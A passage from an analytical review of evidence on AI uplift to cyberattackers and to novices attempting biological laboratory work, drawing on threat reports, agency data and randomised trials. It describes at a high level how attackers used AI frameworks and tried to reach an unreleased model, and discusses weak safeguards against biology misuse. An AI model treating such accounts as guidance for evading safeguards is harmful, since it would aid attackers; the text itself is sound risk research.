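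But Anthropic has no comparison group. It defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without, and nobody can observe the same hacktivist working for a month without Claude. The statement that these campaigns would recently have needed many skilled people is the judgement of experienced investigators, not a measurement. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and Mirai showed ten years earlier how far a tiny group could reach.

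The company also sees only its own users, so it misses attackers who use other companies' models or run an open-weight model on their own machines, unless someone else reports them. It chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel, which could exaggerate the danger, since the ordinary misuser is less capable than the hacktivist. The report could also understate the danger, because it would not include attackers careful enough to avoid detection.

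As a rough estimate from RAND's ladder, a tenfold productivity gain from AI would still leave the hacktivist well short of a crime syndicate or a leading state on labour alone. A month's work would amount to ten person-months, which falls between OC2 and OC3. An OC3 operation, typical of a syndicate, takes about 60 person-months if "several months" means six, or six times as much. An OC4 operation, standard for a leading state, takes 1,200, or 120 times as much.

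States have the same tools, so their labour may grow by a similar factor. If so, the gap closes only where extra labour stops being useful. One person with AI agents may already have all the labour needed to break into a small organisation with an old, unpatched website, and a team of a hundred would have little advantage there. The larger team would still have an advantage against a ministry with its own security staff.

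The published campaigns fit this pattern. The attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords, unpatched systems and messages that tricked staff, and none of the campaigns depended on an entirely new kind of attack. AI mainly increased the volume of attacks. The hacktivist got into a third of the targets, which is plenty for someone who wants to expose a political movement but a poor success rate for someone who needs to get into one particular target.

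The fifth attacker in the table had the stated goal of reaching an unreleased Claude model. After finding a method that worked on one AI supplier, the attacker repeated it with small changes against about thirty others in four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed. A single failure can't prove much, particularly against a company that employs full-time security staff, but this is the clearest case in the report of a non-state attacker going after a specific, well-defended asset.

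More volume is dangerous in its own right, because it reaches targets that weren't worth attacking before. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a small firm would pay a $2,000 ransom one time in ten, so an attack on it brings in $200 on average. If the attack takes $500 of a skilled criminal's time, it loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $20, each attack makes an average profit of $180, and there are millions of small firms. Anthropic argues more generally that AI lowers the cost of a campaign and leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged.

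### What government agencies have seen

The NCSC handles incidents regardless of which AI model the attackers used, so its records are a useful check on Anthropic's. Its annual review covers almost the same period, September 2025 to August 2026. In that year the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and rated 80 as nationally significant (Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Most successful attacks used familiar methods. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, including fraudulent messages and the misuse of valid accounts.

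Through the autumn of 2026, the agency's officials expected a rise in attacks that had not yet come. Software makers had been repairing flaws at record rates since June, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform hacking within months, but by late September attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months. Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in step with the number of flaws found.

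Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. This is compatible with the earlier statement, which compared attacks with a surge in discovered flaws. The NCSC counted only attacks that use AI, which could rise because criminals are using AI for the same work they did before. It attributed the rise largely to free hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

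The NCSC's account, reported in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, is more restrained than Anthropic's. The agency found that the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. It also found that they exploit no new weaknesses, that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that they are noisy and therefore easy to detect. It warned that future versions might be quieter.

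Government evidence supports Anthropic's claim that different classes of attacker now share the same tools. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these frameworks, Artex, so an investigator who finds traces of it learns little about who the intruder was. Artex was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

Even before AI, states had less of an advantage in technique than their reputation suggests. The NCSC notes that state-linked hackers often get in through flaws for which the victim hasn't installed an available patch. If many state operations never needed rare skill, a lone actor can use the same methods without having a state's overall capability. This helps explain how Anthropic can find similar methods across attackers while the NCSC still sees large differences in who attacks what.

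Horne said in June that hostile states were behind three quarters of the attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure over the previous year, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. Lone actors and criminals may be able to attack power stations but prefer victims who pay. Either way, wider access to tools hasn't yet led to a matching increase in the range of targets they attack.

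The NCSC expects that to change in part. It now thinks it "highly likely" (about an 80% to 90% chance) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is mostly used by criminals. The NCSC still expects states to carry out the most disruptive operations, and it names China as the country best placed to use AI against infrastructure.

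### Putting numbers on the risk

Murray and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to turn evidence of this kind into figures. Eight of the twenty researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They built models of nine attack scenarios, several of which they tied to RAND's levels, such as ransomware by OC3 groups and the disruption of infrastructure by OC4 ones. Each model multiplies four factors to give the expected damage per year:

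Expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers further split the chance of success into a series of steps from the ATT&CK catalogue. They first estimated every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if AI models reached given scores on Cybench, which tests how well a model solves hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which tests how well it finds and repairs flaws in real software. Finally, they drew thousands of random values from the estimates to see how much the total could vary.

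In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of 2025 raised the expected harm above the level without AI. The increase was much larger in the hypothetical case where a model could reliably complete every task in both tests. All four factors contributed in some scenarios, and none dominated. Across the scenarios, AI did not consistently favour weak attackers or strong ones, which doesn't fit the idea that it mainly helps novices or that it mainly helps states.

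Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and their method shows why. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates, discussed their differences and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. For the other scenarios, language models played the experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers. The models' estimates of the chances of success were close to the human specialists' estimates, but they often predicted much less uplift in quantities such as the number of attackers.

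The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about chances of success, partly because a chance can't exceed 100%. If it starts at 50%, two experts can differ by at most a factor of two about how far AI raises it, whereas the number of attempts has no upper limit. The disagreement grew as the test tasks became harder.

As in any chain model, multiplying the factors magnifies the differences between experts' estimates. Suppose 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected total is $10 million a year. An expert who thinks AI raises all four factors by 30% would estimate about $29 million, while one who thinks it doubles them would estimate $160 million. Neither expert's estimate of any single factor is extreme, but their totals differ more than fivefold.

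It is especially hard to judge how much AI helps established criminal groups, because they already have skill, tools and experience. The effect depends on what limits them now. If a ransomware gang is short of skilled people, AI would probably multiply its attacks. If it is short of victims who can pay, or of people to negotiate and launder the proceeds, AI would probably speed up its break-ins but leave its income much the same. Hacking tests can't show which limit applies, because none of them measures how well a model extracts a ransom.

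The published evidence is mixed. In 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would give organised crime only minimal help in making malicious software, the lowest rating it gave any class of attacker for that stage. In 2026, AI agents did nearly all the work when one ShinyHunters affiliate copied access credentials for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. Anthropic doesn't report how much money that affiliate made.

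### What still separates the classes

States can spend longer on an intrusion than most criminals, who need it to make money. In one case, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft in hours, which suits people who want to sell data before the victim notices. The Russian operator, by contrast, had workflows that rebuilt a tool whenever security products detected it, and spent days working out how a stolen drone vision system functioned. AI can supply some persistence because agents don't tire, and the Changsha team's research on software flaws continued while its members were away. But AI doesn't give criminals a reason to stay hidden for a year in a network that yields no income.

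Knowledge of the target is just as uneven. The Russian operator targeted particular people, including Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, and broke into hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach them when they travelled. The operator had to know who mattered, where they were likely to go and what their employers were building. Models can gather much of that from public sources, and the operator used AI for this too. But models can't supply what an intelligence service learns from informants and intercepted messages, or the knowledge of a closed facility that Stuxnet's developers needed.

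AI hasn't changed who has legal protection. The three builders of Mirai pleaded guilty in a US court within about a year of their attacks. An intelligence officer who breaks into a foreign ministry is paid to do it and risks arrest only when traveling. Attackers without that protection need to hide well, and many don't. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate left a server address and several passwords exposed, and the noisy frameworks that the NCSC describes make hiding harder. Some criminals have part of the protection that state hackers have because they live in countries that won't prosecute or extradite them.

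The Changsha team is hard to classify by this measure. Its collection of material on foreign armed forces matched a state's interests, and one member was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. But all of its hands-on intrusions targeted victims inside China, where it had the most to fear from the police. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but doesn't name a sponsor. The students may have been practising, working for someone, or both.

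The difficulty of turning access into money limits only attackers who need money. The Russian-speaking actor who attacked the AI companies had earlier stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and asked for between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, though this doesn't show that the actor received any money. Another attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting flaws, while also extorting them. Hacktivists need publicity and states need information, so neither has to find a buyer. A lone actor with a political motive therefore avoids a step that holds back a lone criminal with the same skills.

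Access to the strongest models may be becoming another difference between states and lone hackers. None of the cyber misuse Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. A state with its own AI industry can use unreleased models, while a lone hacker is limited to models that are on sale, stolen or free to download. The size of the state's advantage therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

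## Does AI help novices do laboratory work, or only plan it?

An AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself because the work is done on a computer. In a biology laboratory, a chatbot can only advise the person doing the experiment. Before 2025, almost nobody had measured how much that advice helped beginners, because early tests assessed only written answers.

### Tests on paper

In 2024, RAND published one of the first such tests, a red-team study in which participants played the attackers. Thirty-six people planned imaginary attacks in small teams, some with a chatbot and some with the internet alone. The chatbot made no significant difference to how workable the plans were.

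OpenAI ran a similar test for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It randomly assigned novices and experts to work with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The test questions covered every main stage of a biological attack. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o helped too little to reach a "medium" risk rating.

In 2025 Anthropic found that novices with Claude did notably better on planning tasks about acquiring biological weapons. The result contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, point out that earlier trials of this kind usually tested one model with very few people, sometimes eight or ten.

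Their own study, which is separate from the Tsinghua project on attacker profiles, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of hard biology questions. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long computing task, and the researchers randomly chose who could use AI. The AI users could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

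AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so they were right about three and a half times as often. That is a little less than "4.16 times more accurate" suggests, because the study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares right answers with wrong ones. At 5% accuracy there is one right answer for every 19 wrong ones, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gain.

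On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison favours the novices somewhat, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

AI didn't help on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology exercise for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants without AI scored 58%, and those with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues think that providing the paper turned the task from finding information into reading it. If so, AI helped on the other sets partly by finding the right source. But the exercise had other problems, including that the models refused some requests and the researchers accidentally left out a section of the instructions.

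The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. But on a set of unusually varied short-answer questions, novices using AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

About 90% of the participants with AI didn't mention any difficulty with the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But that figure would include anyone who had trouble and didn't mention it, and the study took place before Anthropic blocked most biology questions on Fable 5.

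### Ten people at Los Alamos

The first laboratory results came from a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025). The researchers asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five people had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

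On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, against one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A chemical analysis confirmed that samples from three people in the AI group and two in the internet group contained the intended protein.

With groups this small, chance could easily produce the first-attempt gap. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed regardless, the AI group would contain at least three of the four about 26% of the time. Scientists also helped anyone who was stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

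The pilot was more useful for observing how people work with a chatbot. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had none. They found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to text. The text-only model didn't seem to invent buttons, but some volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

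Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like theirs should describe how people succeed and fail, since nobody is likely to recruit enough participants for a firm statistical result. But a large trial had already finished when they published.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran that trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Righetti, who made the estimates of lone-wolf risk, co-authored the paper on it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants, each with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Four fifths were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so many were close to having the "basic technical background" in Anthropic's lower threshold.

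The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had no protocols and no instruction beyond safety training, and had to work out which materials they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked.

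Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each had come from. Before the trial began, the team registered its main measure of success, the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
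|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the main measure or on any single task. It came closest in growing cells, where the AI group was 14 percentage points ahead and succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that gap was significant (80% against 63%), but the researchers made several comparisons, which raises the odds that one looks significant by chance.

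### What nine finishers can show

The percentages in the last row represent four people in the AI group and five in the internet group. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the two rates would have been nearly equal, and if two more had, the AI group's rate would have been higher.

The risk ratio was 0.79, meaning people with AI were about a fifth less likely to finish. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

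Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and chose the number of participants to give their trial a 90% chance of detecting a gap that size. But the tasks were much harder than they had expected. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

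The share of people who complete all three core tasks also depends on whether the same people succeed at each one. Active Site explains the low completion rates with a chain model. Multiplying the success rates for the three tasks, which assumes they are independent, gives 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group. Actual completion was several times higher in both groups, and the internet group did better than the AI group, so success was concentrated in a few capable people.

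The design accounts for some of this, because nobody could try to produce the virus before growing cells successfully. The rest depends on how many people succeeded at both tasks. In the internet group, about 14 people assembled the DNA, about nine produced the virus, and five did both. In the AI group, about 12 assembled the DNA, about 14 produced the virus, and four did both. The AI group therefore had slightly more successes in total but did worse on the main measure because fewer people succeeded at both tasks. With numbers this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

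Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for each participant's general skill and each task's difficulty. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI is 1.42 times the rate without it. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that if the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range. The chance that AI helped at all is about 85%.

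The researchers added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the tests they had planned. Choosing a method that late makes it easier to pick one that gives a convenient result, although the other statistical models they tried gave similar pooled estimates. The upper end of the interval may be the most useful result, because it means mid-2025 AI probably didn't triple these novices' chances of success on a typical task.

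The AI group also seemed to make more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 of 22 independent results would be, because the same people took part throughout and had to complete each step to reach the next. In a model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI users got further was still between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

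### Why the gains shrank in the laboratory

The written study and the laboratory trial used many of the same models at about the same time. On the written questions, novices with AI answered correctly about 3.5 times as often (confidence interval roughly 2.4 to 5.3). In the laboratory, the estimate for a typical task was 1.42 times, with an interval reaching 2.62. The ranges barely overlap, so the difference probably isn't just noise. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, concludes that barriers to thinking are falling faster than barriers to doing.

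The obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Sterile technique and the look of healthy cells may be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Working scientists appear to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

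But the trial also suggests that practical skill is not always the hard part. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells in eight weeks with no teacher, although many experts expected this to be difficult for beginners because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. In the dispute over tacit knowledge, this result supports Brent and McKelvey's view that people can learn some of it from recorded instruction.

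Wrong advice was a larger problem than the first analysis suggested. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back through the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. They looked at the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that a person can do entirely on a computer.

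Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, and another four used the right materials with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose work could have succeeded, so the success rate among them was 41%. The original analysis gave a rate of 21% because it counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, although many of them had asked for several materials, of which only some were right. That count made the failures appear to come from poor handling.

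The 41% may overstate the participants' practical skill, because people who spotted bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, about half of those who started the task were on course to fail before their technique mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models had often given them incorrect advice.

An expert might have caught the mistakes. Experts write most of the questions in AI biology tests, using precise technical terms, but a beginner often doesn't know what to ask and, as Ouagrham-Gormley warned, can't tell good advice from bad. In the written study, participants using AI were right only about 45% of the time when they were completely confident in an answer. A similar mistake in the laboratory could waste days of work.

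Participants also used AI very unevenly. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped a model identify what was wrong with an experiment. Hong and colleagues suspect that four hours of training was too little. However, neither people who used AI more nor those who uploaded more images were clearly better at growing cells. Prior biology experience didn't clearly change how much AI helped either, but everyone in the trial was a novice, so this provides little evidence about people with real training.

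Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it grew less convinced that it helped.

Limited time may explain some of the rest. The sessions totaled 156 hours, about four working weeks, and participants weren't allowed to study at home. By Righetti's rule of thumb, about a third of would-be attackers who put in one month would still be working after three. A minority of real attackers would therefore have much longer to learn from their failures than anyone in the trial did.

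### Would newer models help more?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the consequential mistakes the team identified, and that the 2025 models were much less reliable when a question was badly written. They expect that future trials could find larger effects. On this reading, the 2025 result comes from a brief period when models were good enough to impress beginners but still made mistakes at important moments.

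If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA. That is 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. This estimate is optimistic for the reason already given, and it covers only one task. Most of those people would still have had to grow the cells and produce the virus, and more than four fifths of the AI group failed to produce the virus.

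The evidence that newer models give better advice covers only their answers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a test meant to be closer to daily laboratory work, in which models interpret raw data from 100 routine experiments, including ambiguous images and failed runs. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI lists ways in which models still fall short. A model that interprets a failed experiment correctly could help with one of the novices' main problems, as long as the novice thinks to show it the result.

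METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published the views of one of the trial's authors on how far to trust it. A trial could understate real-world help for two reasons. Its result depends on how well people use the model as well as on what the model can do, and many participants may have been slow to learn to use it well. Other companies may also need months to build useful tools around a new model. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

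Other features of the trial probably made the work easier than it would be for a lone actor. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Participants did not have to work in secret. They did the tasks separately and did not have to combine them into a single project, a step Ouagrham-Gormley considers one of the main obstacles in real weapons programmes. These conditions raise the success rate of both groups, so they may exaggerate what a novice can do without necessarily exaggerating how much AI adds.

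The difficulty of the task also affects whether a trial can detect uplift. At Los Alamos, the task was easy enough for most people to finish without AI, which left little room for improvement. Active Site's full sequence was so hard that hardly anyone finished it with or without AI. The individual tasks of intermediate difficulty were the most informative.

A direct test would repeat the trial with current models. In early November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work. The first trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, but METR says the bigger obstacle was finding people who could run it, since the work took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was under way. METR's co-author proposes a trial about every six months, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing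 it.

That schedule depends on the company being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release, so it wouldn't work for open-weight models.

### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of Active Site's trial before they saw it. The table gives the median forecast for the share of trial participants who would complete all three core tasks.

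| Forecasters | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because virologists know the work best and have forgotten how hard it is to begin. The groups were so small, though, that the differences could be partly chance. Most forecasters were wrong about AI in the same direction, as were the trial's designers.

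Forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters made much larger cuts to their estimates of whether novices could build a virus.

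Parry and colleagues then asked how a different result would change estimates of outbreak risk. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices finished with AI and 5% finished without it, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

One possible explanation of that relationship is that only part of the risk depended on novices' success. If that part was about a third of the 0.3% total, and the rest came from accidents, trained people and states, a fivefold gain in novices' success would raise the total to 0.7%. If half of novices succeeded, ten times the 5% rate, the total would be 1.2%, close to the forecasters' median of 1.3% for that case. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and some may have taken a strong result as a sign that AI would also help more capable people.

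These figures are informed people's judgments about what a trial result would mean, and no outbreak data exist to check them against. They can still help a company or government decide in advance how to respond to a new result, because they estimate how much risk it implies. The forecasters put the yearly risk below 1% if a quarter of novices with AI succeeded and above 1% if half did, and neither risk is negligible for a disaster on that scale.

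After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected about 7% of novices with AI to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given how wrong their first forecasts had been. Parry and colleagues point out that AI scores on written tests have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

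## Do trained people and teams gain more from AI than novices?

The laboratory trials of AI help recruited novices, but the leaders of Aum's biological programme had scientific or medical training, and so did the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters. Novices may therefore be the wrong group to watch. A novice needs help with almost every part of a biological project, including noticing when the help is wrong. A trained biologist may lack only one or two things, such as a method from a neighbouring field, so a weaker model could be enough. If so, experts may get dangerous help from AI long before novices succeed in a trial.

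Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. In Hong and colleagues' 153-person laboratory trial, many novices followed bad advice, which fits the idea that training helps people judge AI's answers, but the trial had no trained group for comparison.

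### Few experts, many novices

Novices are still worth watching mainly because there are so many of them. Righetti estimated how the risk from lone actors would change if AI gave strong help with both laboratory work and planning. The last two rows of the table come from multiplying Righetti's figures for headcount, ability and intent.

| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Others |
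|---|---|---|---|
| Share able to make a known virus, at present | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share able with strong AI help | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Expected attempts by able people per year, at present | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Expected attempts per year with strong AI help | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

People with doctorates gain 20 percentage points and people with bachelor's degrees only 10, yet the doctorate holders' share of expected attempts falls from about half to a tenth. Part of this drop comes from Righetti's assumption that the two less trained groups would try twice as often if the work became easier. Without that assumption, the doctorate holders' share would be 17%. They would have to be about ten times as likely to try as Righetti assumes to make up half of the attempts in the last row, and the evidence on intent is too weak to rule this out.

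If AI has so far helped only people with doctorates, expected attempts rise from 0.017 to 0.026 a year, or by about half. Once it helps everyone, they rise elevenfold. Testing whether AI helps experts would therefore give an earlier warning, but of a much smaller increase in risk.

Novices are also harder to screen. Security checks on laboratory staff don't cover a person working at home, who also has no colleagues to notice odd behavior. But insiders have already passed those checks. Anthropic similarly vets biologists who want to use Mythos, and they are the group best able to misuse it.

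Some developers deliberately leave trained people out of their trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning with more than 500 participants. For the biological scenario, the researchers chose people who had passed at least one relevant university course but had not finished a biology degree. They argue that more skilled people already know enough to plan or carry out an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect of AI. They add that safety policies focus mostly on whether a model creates new attackers.

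Experts' existing skill need not inflate the gain measured in a randomised trial, because the comparison group would be experts without AI, and whatever they could do anyway would cancel out. A trial can also test the claim that experts already know enough, and Anthropic's trials suggest that this is wrong for most biologists with doctorates.

In Amazon's biological scenario, the attacker was a lone actor with $7,500, and the model made no material difference to the quality of the plans. The model provided material uplift only in the radiological scenario. After adding safeguards, Amazon repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded its limits.

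### Plans written by people with doctorates

The 2024 OpenAI exercise that Walsh used in a chain model allows a rough comparison between levels of training, because half of the participants were biologists with doctorates and half were students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant. The gap between the groups may also partly reflect the software, because the biologists used a research version of the model that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one. Gupta and colleagues also list a 2024 trial in which Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 among 30 experts.

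The results were clearer by 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no experience of weapons or of defence against them. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

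People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet group. They made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6. Nobody in any group wrote a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical errors. These results are evidence against the idea that trained biologists already know all they need, although the participants had much less time than a real attacker would.

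These averages are noisy. In a separate trial, ten people with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the group with its successor. They could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but the groups were small enough that chance could also explain the difference.

A fall from an average of 6.6 critical errors to 4.3 could matter a good deal. If each of the 18 possible errors were equally likely and independent, about one protocol in 3,700 would have no critical errors at the higher average, and about one in 136 at the lower. Anthropic would regard an average below 1.8 as notable, and at 1.8 about 15% of protocols would have none. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors cluster at the hard steps, but they show how the average can improve for several model generations while every protocol still fails, and how usable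 protocols could then appear quite quickly.

Anthropic also ran the model five times without a biologist. With extra software tools, it averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the people using it. On this task, a doctorate seems to have added little to what the model could write alone. This weakens the argument that only trained people can get much out of a model, at least when the task is to assemble published knowledge.

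Specialists did better on tasks with no published answer. Ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan an imaginary biological catastrophe, and graders found no plan that was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model sometimes added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem. Specialists in virology and weapons defence, however, consistently used it to develop largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic calls the model a "force-multiplier" of abilities that people already have.

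These specialists judged their own plans, however, and Anthropic accepts that experts can find credible routes to such harm without AI. They rated the model's help from 0 to 4, with a median of 2, meaning it saved them meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several thought it helped most where they knew least. One warned that people may not recognise mistakes outside their own field.

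### Pairs and teams

In its June 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with doctorates with AI specialists. Each pair spent 16 hours on a beneficial problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

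Anthropic considers the generalists' taking the top two places the strongest single sign that the model might replace scarce expertise, which is the concern behind its higher biological threshold. But if all six pairs had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time. No pair worked without AI, so the exercise can't show whether the model closed a gap between generalists and specialists or 16 hours was too short for specialist knowledge to matter. The 72.5 days are also the graders' estimate, with no measured comparison.

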